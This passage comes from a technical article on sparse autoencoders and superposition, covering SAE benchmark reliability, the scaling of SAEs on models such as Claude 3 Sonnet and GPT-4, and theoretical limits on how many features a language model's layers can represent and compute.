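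2. When features i and j are active together, their contributions to each latent add up. Latent i is then exact only if feature j contributes nothing to it.
3. This holds for every pair, so each latent must ignore all the other features completely. That requires N independent readings, but an activation with D coordinates provides at most D.

The three arrows at 120° meet the first condition but not the second, since two equally active features each read at half strength.

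The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed combination in a single pass. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, a simple encoder can still do well on most inputs. The probe score of 0.974, for example, is close to perfect. The theorem therefore does little to explain why SAEs score 0.88 or less at detecting which features are active, although it matters more for estimating how strong those features are.

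More flexible encoders helped in their experiments. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input, using 16 features in eight dimensions with three active. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher on the feature values and about 10% higher on the directions. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and encoders trained on the true feature values, an encoder with an extra layer beat the simple one by slightly more than it had in the small setting.

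Matching Pursuit also searches for a good explanation of each input but gave poor results, probably because no correct sparse explanation was available for most inputs in its test. In SynthSAEBench, the latents can cover only a quarter of the features, so most activations contain something that no correct choice of latents can reproduce. A more powerful search then finds better ways to approximate the missing part with the wrong latents. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, used independent features and gave the SAE enough latents for all of them. Matching Pursuit is also greedy and can't undo an early mistake, so its poor results don't rule out other kinds of search.

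### Whether existing benchmarks would detect the problem

Researchers can't calculate recovery or detection scores for a language model because they don't know its true features. They rely on indirect tests instead, several of which are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial versions of three such tests and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench.

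- **Sparse probing** measures how well a few latents predict a concept. It generally rose with recovery, but with 16 latents per probe, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** measures whether removing latents damages a probe for one concept without affecting related ones. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with recovery.
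- **Spurious correlation removal** measures whether removing latents can correct a deliberately biased probe. It ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The most reliable test on real language models was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, but similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with this test. These results also weaken some of the evidence for reweighting Matryoshka SAEs, since that evidence includes improved scores on targeted probe perturbation.

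The study supports using known features to measure the effects of interference, but it doesn't independently validate SynthSAEBench, because Chanin treats the benchmark's recovery and detection scores as correct and checks whether other tests agree with them. An SAE design that does well on artificial features could still do badly on a language model's features.

### The comparison with a billion features

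Chanin and Garriga-Alonso liken the benchmark to a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma-2-2B, but they compare only mean max overlap. This is the average overlap between each feature and its closest neighbour, while the interference on a reading comes from all the active features together.

With 34 equally strong features active, the noise is 21% of the signal in the benchmark and 13% in a 2,048-dimensional layer. The larger layer would need about 91 active features to reach 21%. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, but it could be higher than that. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs on Gemma-2-2B did best at sparse probing with around 200 active latents. If 200 features are active in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the noise is about 29% of the signal, and the benchmark is too easy because it has less noise.

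The number of false detections also depends on how many features are absent. With 34 active features and a threshold at half the signal, a billion features in 2,048 dimensions would give about 52,000 false detections per input, compared with about 140 in the benchmark. Each reading is less noisy than in the benchmark, but far more absent features could be falsely detected.

An SAE would also cover far less of the larger set. The benchmark's SAEs have one latent for every four features, while an SAE with 65,536 latents would have one for about every 15,000. If the uncovered features are active often enough in total, they add variance that the SAE can reconstruct only by misusing its latents.

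Finally, the benchmark places its features almost at random, so which features overlap is unrelated to which occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't model more complex feature geometry and don't know what levels of correlation, hierarchy or superposition would be realistic. In a language model, features that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", may also overlap, so the same mean max overlap could do either more or less harm than in the benchmark.

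## Whether real networks could hold vastly more features than dimensions

The strong form of the superposition claim is that a layer a few thousand dimensions wide carries millions, billions or trillions of features. In a layer of 8,192 dimensions, a million features would mean about 120 per dimension, and a trillion would mean about 120 million. Ten trillion would be roughly one feature for every token of text in a large model's training data. For this claim to hold, each feature needs its own direction, some decoder must be able to recover the feature from typical activations, and the network must compute the feature from the input and use it.

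Pairwise geometry allows all of these counts, since even with ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with any other averages only 0.083. The other main argument for the claim is that SAEs keep finding interpretable latents as they grow.

### Autoencoders with millions of latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's production language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. Many latents had a clear meaning, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images. The share of dead latents, which never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively. That leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents,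 so the live count was still rising at the largest size, but more slowly than the total.

Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set of features. Adler and Shavit cite this work in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) when they write that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, a number extrapolated from about 12 million live latents.

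Also in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. The main open releases since then have been smaller. The largest SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) have a million latents, and the largest in Qwen-Scope, which Qwen released in 2026 for its own models, have about 131,000.

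| Model | Year | Latents | Width | Latents per dimension | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 34 million | Undisclosed | Unknown | Under 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million | Undisclosed | Unknown | Not listed |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 1 million | 5,376 | 190 | 10 to 150 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2025 | 1 million | 640 | 1,600 | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2026 | 131,072 | 2,048 | 64 | 100 |
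| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 81,920 | 5,120 | 16 | 50 |

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, estimates the ratio of SAE latents to dimensions for Claude 3 Sonnet by assuming it has the same width as GPT-3, about 12,000 dimensions. The largest SAE would then have around 2,800 latents per dimension, or around 1,000 counting only live ones.

Researchers choose the number of latents, so these ratios don't measure how many features a model has. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a hundredth of the parameters of the largest but eight times as many latents per dimension, because researchers trained SAEs with the same number of latents on both.

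### What the autoencoders leave unexplained

The Claude SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% was missing. Published figures for other models are often much better, but they can be misleading. In some models, a few enormous activations put nearly all the variance along one direction, and an SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score whatever else it misses. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

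unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w).

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These figures imply that the dominant direction holds about 99.9% of the total variance.

The error also varies between layers. For the SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained share on the paper's task prompts ranges from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22.

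The missing variance could come from a great many features or from relatively few. Suppose that 300 active latents explain 65% of the variance, and that the rest comes from features of similar strength. About 160 more features would then be active on each token. They could be drawn from a huge population of rare features or from a few thousand common features that the SAE represents badly, and the error could be the same size in either case.

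### Computing features as well as storing them

Computation limits the number of features much more than storage does. Adler and Shavit derive their limit for on-or-off features by counting:

1. A task is an ordered list of P pairs of input features. The network must report, for each pair, whether both features are present.
2. One architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing from task to task. There are at least P! (P factorial) ordered lists, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(P!) bits, or about P log₂(P/e).
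3. A network with a fixed number of D-by-D weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has on the order of D² bits.
4. P can therefore be at most of order D²/log D.

A harder version of the proof gives the same limit when the network is allowed to make some errors. For a single weight matrix at D = 8,192, the count in the second step allows about 45 million outputs at 16 bits per weight, or about 6 million if training uses only 2 bits per weight.

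Several of the assumptions could fail in a language model, and the fixed number of matrices is the easiest to relax. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total that later layers can read, so a late activation can carry features from many earlier layers. The limit then depends on the number of parameters in the whole network. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 billion outputs at 16 bits per parameter and 4.6 billion at 2 bits.

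The order of the outputs may not matter either, because later layers can learn to read them in whatever order they come. For unordered lists with some errors allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to P. This weaker result removes the logarithm from the limit on P, but P is still limited to order D² for a fixed depth.

The most important assumption is that the list of pairs is arbitrary. The limit need not apply to a single specialised function that follows a simple rule. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a network that computes every pair of its m inputs, so its parameters don't need to specify which pairs matter. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so its ReLU output is positive only when at least two of those inputs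 are active. A linear probe detects whether inputs A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes trigger these neurons too, but the average error is small if few features are active.

This works even when the inputs are in superposition, at a width of order √m times powers of log m. Ignoring the logarithms, a layer of width D could take D² inputs and make about D⁴/2 pairs of them readable. But the logarithms are large. As written, the construction connects each neuron to each input with probability (log m)²/√D, which for a million inputs exceeds 1 unless the layer has more than about 36,000 neurons, even with natural logarithms.

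Language probably lies between these two cases. Some combinations follow rules, such as a month with a year, while others are arbitrary facts that have to take up parameters, such as which author wrote which book.

### What the constructions guarantee at real sizes

A deep network must also compute with features it has already computed, and small errors in reading them can build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues limit this buildup by alternating computing layers with correction layers, which round the noisy values back towards 0 or 1. They sketch a proof that a network of width D can then imitate a circuit with about D^1.5 features per layer on nearly all allowed inputs. Adler and Shavit's construction gets closer to D² and makes no errors.

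*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* attributes the gap between D^1.5 and D² to whether approximate or thresholded values pass between the stages. Shi and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because any linear readout with an error below one half becomes exact after a threshold. The two results also differ in their tasks and the inputs they cover.

Neither construction guarantees much capacity when dozens of features are active. The width that Hänni and colleagues need grows as k², where k is the number of active features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 8,192 could emulate a circuit only about 19 features wide at k = 34. Adler and Shavit's basic construction allows two active features, and extending it to k features multiplies the required size by about k2^k, which is nearly 600 billion at k = 34. A trained network may do much better because it can tolerate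 errors that the proofs don't allow. The constructions are evidence about how capacity can grow with width, but not about how many features a real layer computes.

### Parameters

A different limit comes from the cost of specifying the directions. A direction in 8,192 dimensions consists of 8,192 numbers, so a 70-billion-parameter model of that width has room for

70,000,000,000 / 8,192 ≈ 8.5 million

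independently chosen direction vectors. That is about 1,000 per dimension, even if every parameter goes towards storing directions. If each feature needs one vector to detect it and another to write it, the number halves.

An SAE can easily exceed this budget. One with 34 million latents on a layer of this width would have about 550 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as the model itself. The model's weights therefore could not determine all of the SAE's directions independently. Many would have to be combinations of other directions, or reflect patterns in the text.

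The 8.5 million figure isn't a strict limit, because directions don't have to be independent or precise. For example, suppose each direction uses only 20 of the 8,192 coordinates, each with the same size and either sign. Specifying the coordinates and signs takes about 220 bits, or about 14 parameters at 16 bits each. Two such directions chosen at random typically overlap by 0.011, the same as ordinary random directions. At that rate, 70 billion parameters could specify about 5 billion directions, although a network would also need some way to compute the features from such compressed weights.

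With ten trillion features, the same model would have only 0.11 bits per feature, less than the one bit needed to record a yes-or-no choice. The model could therefore hold trillions of features only if simple rules generate nearly all of them from a much smaller set.

### Precision and training data

Finite precision is a much weaker limit on storage. Shi and colleagues give the basic count. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, then an activation can carry at most

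D log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

With 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, a layer of width 8,192 can carry about 65,000 bits. Specifying which 300 of ten trillion features are active takes only about 11,000 bits. The activation therefore has enough room for the information, but a simple readout may not be able to extract it. At this width, with random directions, the best threshold readout can handle about 120 active features out of a million, or about 75 out of a trillion, if it is allowed one false detection and one miss per input.

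Training data limits the number of features mainly because the rarest ones may occur too seldom to learn. With a trillion features and 300 active per token, the average feature would occur once in 3.3 billion tokens, or about 4,500 times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. That may be enough to learn from, but feature frequencies are probably very uneven, so most features would be rarer than average. Suppose the 100 most common features are always active, and the frequency of the rest falls in proportion to 1/i^1.5, where i is a feature's rank. The average number active is still about 300, but only about 3 billion of the trillion features would occur 100 times or more. A flatter distribution would raise this number.

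SAEs train on far less text than the models they describe. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen-Scope used 0.5 billion tokens. If a model had a trillion features, the average one would probably not appear in that much text, and it would appear only about 12 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train an SAE on GPT-4. Researchers could collect more data. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model. But current SAEs could not detect most of a trillion features, so failing to find them is not evidence that they don't exist.

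### Whether training finds such computations

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The earliest evidence that training can find them comes from an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network learned to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues also describe later work by Adler and others (2025), who trained two-layer networks on pairwise tasks. The signs of the learned weights showed a pattern from Adler and Shavit's construction, in which inputs share groups of neurons that serve particular outputs.

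More recent experiments show that such evidence can easily mislead. Shi and colleagues recount that Braun and others (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The obvious solution is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which Braun and others took as a sign that it was computing more features than it had neurons.

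Bhagat and others (2026) found a different source for the advantage. The network received its inputs through a fixed random embedding and had a connection that carried them past the neurons. Together, these changed the task from computing ReLU(f) to computing

ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M is a matrix of small overlaps between the embedding directions. The second term is linear, so the network could reduce its loss by fitting part of it without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and others set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, and further training did not bring it back. Their curves come from single runs and they did not fully explain the mechanism, but this is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

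Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the extra connection and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the other half. When they raised the error to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features, probably because higher powers penalise the large errors on ignored features more heavily than many small ones. Under the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This network did compute in superposition, although its outputs were about 19% too weak on average.

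Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the loss and the task. Language models are trained on neither of these losses, so we can't infer from the experiments how much of their computation happens in superposition. We can't use probes to find out either, because probes also succeed on random networks.

### One feature, many latents

Even a perfect count of interpretable latents could be a poor count of features, partly because some features have more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because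 a position on it needs both coordinates and each one constrains the other.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They then altered activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that these models use the day and month circles to answer questions such as which day comes a given number of days after another. These experiments matter because one-dimensional features can also form circles.

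Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sums of many sparse, low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The number of features can still exceed D, but each may take up several dimensions and many latents. An SAE could represent a circle with two latents, but both would have to be active at most points on it, so the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a short arc.

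Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how far this could distort a count. A feature manifold is a curve or surface, such as a circle, along which a feature's values lie. Suppose the loss on one common manifold falls as n^(−β) when n latents cover it, while each ordinary feature needs only one latent and the frequency of the i-th most common one falls as i^(−(1+α)). An SAE that minimises its loss gives each new latent to whatever reduces the loss most:

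- another latent on the manifold gains about n^(−(1+β));
- a latent for the next ordinary feature gains about i^(−(1+α)).

These gains balance when i is about n^((1+β)/(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1, and the manifold takes a growing share of the latents. In one simulation with α = 0.5, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and most of the other latents went to a single manifold.

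Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. In their experiments, SAEs covered a circle with dozens of latents when every point lay at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, a few latents were enough and adding more gave little benefit. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way because one direction represents how strongly the feature is present. They are therefore more like cones, which suggests the extreme case may be uncommon.

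Overlaps between decoder directions support the same conclusion. When latents finely cover a curve, neighbouring latents have nearly identical directions. For example, if 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the next. In the OrtSAE experiments, the ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B had an average closest-neighbour similarity of 0.354, so most of its 65,536 latents were not finely covering curves. Some could have been, and a much larger SAE might behave differently.

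Latents can also multiply without any curved features. As an SAE grows, a latent for a broad topic may split into several for narrower ones. McDougall and colleagues list this splitting as an open problem, along with measuring how much wider SAEs capture that smaller ones miss. The latents added in a larger SAE include both new features and finer divisions of old ones. Matching latents across SAE sizes, as Peng and colleagues did for text-embedding models, helps separate the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a simpler case, in which SAEs spread several latents along the single dominant direction, and the set of latents changes with the random seed.

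Some latents may not reflect anything the model learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70m before and after the model was trained, and both sets of SAEs explained about the same share of the variance. Regularities in the text carry over into the activations even when the weights are random. But variance explained is a crude measure, and latents from the trained model may still be more useful.

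### How many features are plausible

Good evidence supports moderate overcompleteness. Llama 3.1 70B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 8,192 dimensions, so it has about 16 features per dimension from its output directions alone. A much higher estimate, about 1,000 features per dimension, comes from the 12 million live latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet, assuming that the model's width is 12,000 and every latent is a separate feature. Feature splitting and multidimensional features would lower that estimate, and features the SAE missed would raise it.

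Two rough estimates fall in or near the same range. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* uses a rule of thumb that a model of width D can represent about D² things, or 67 million for a width of 8,192. The parameter arithmetic gives 8.5 million independent directions for a 70-billion-parameter model of that width. Guha's geometric estimates are less informative because they range from about 10⁵ to 10¹¹ directions with small overlaps across most of the models, and Guha presents them as how many directions are possible, not how many the models use.

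The best argument for much higher counts is that the methods behind the moderate estimates could not detect very rare features. A sparse autoencoder would probably never learn a separate latent for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, and it can leave a third of the variance unexplained. The network's parameter count doesn't rule out such features if the network builds them from parts it already has, since a million basic features form half a trillion pairs.

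However, most of those pairs don't need directions of their own. When "French" and "legal document" are both active, a later neuron can already detect the pair from their two directions. A separate direction for the pair is useful only if it saves later layers some computation, and it adds noise when the pair is active. If 34 basic features were active and every pair of them had its own direction, another 561 features would be active as well. In 8,192 dimensions, the typical noise on a reading would rise from 6% to 27% of the signal. This extra noise favors giving directions to only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

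Computing a rare feature also uses parameters that could compute more common ones. If two features reduce the loss equally when they occur, one that appears once in a billion tokens reduces the average loss by a thousandth as much as one that appears once in a million. Training therefore favors learning the rarer feature only if computing it takes almost no additional parameters.

Large models could plausibly represent millions of features in a few thousand dimensions, and tens or hundreds of millions are possible if each feature takes few parameters to specify. Billions would require a network to use its parameters very efficiently, and nobody has shown that training achieves this. A count in the trillions makes sense only if it includes combinations that simple rules generate, and most of these would not need their own directions.
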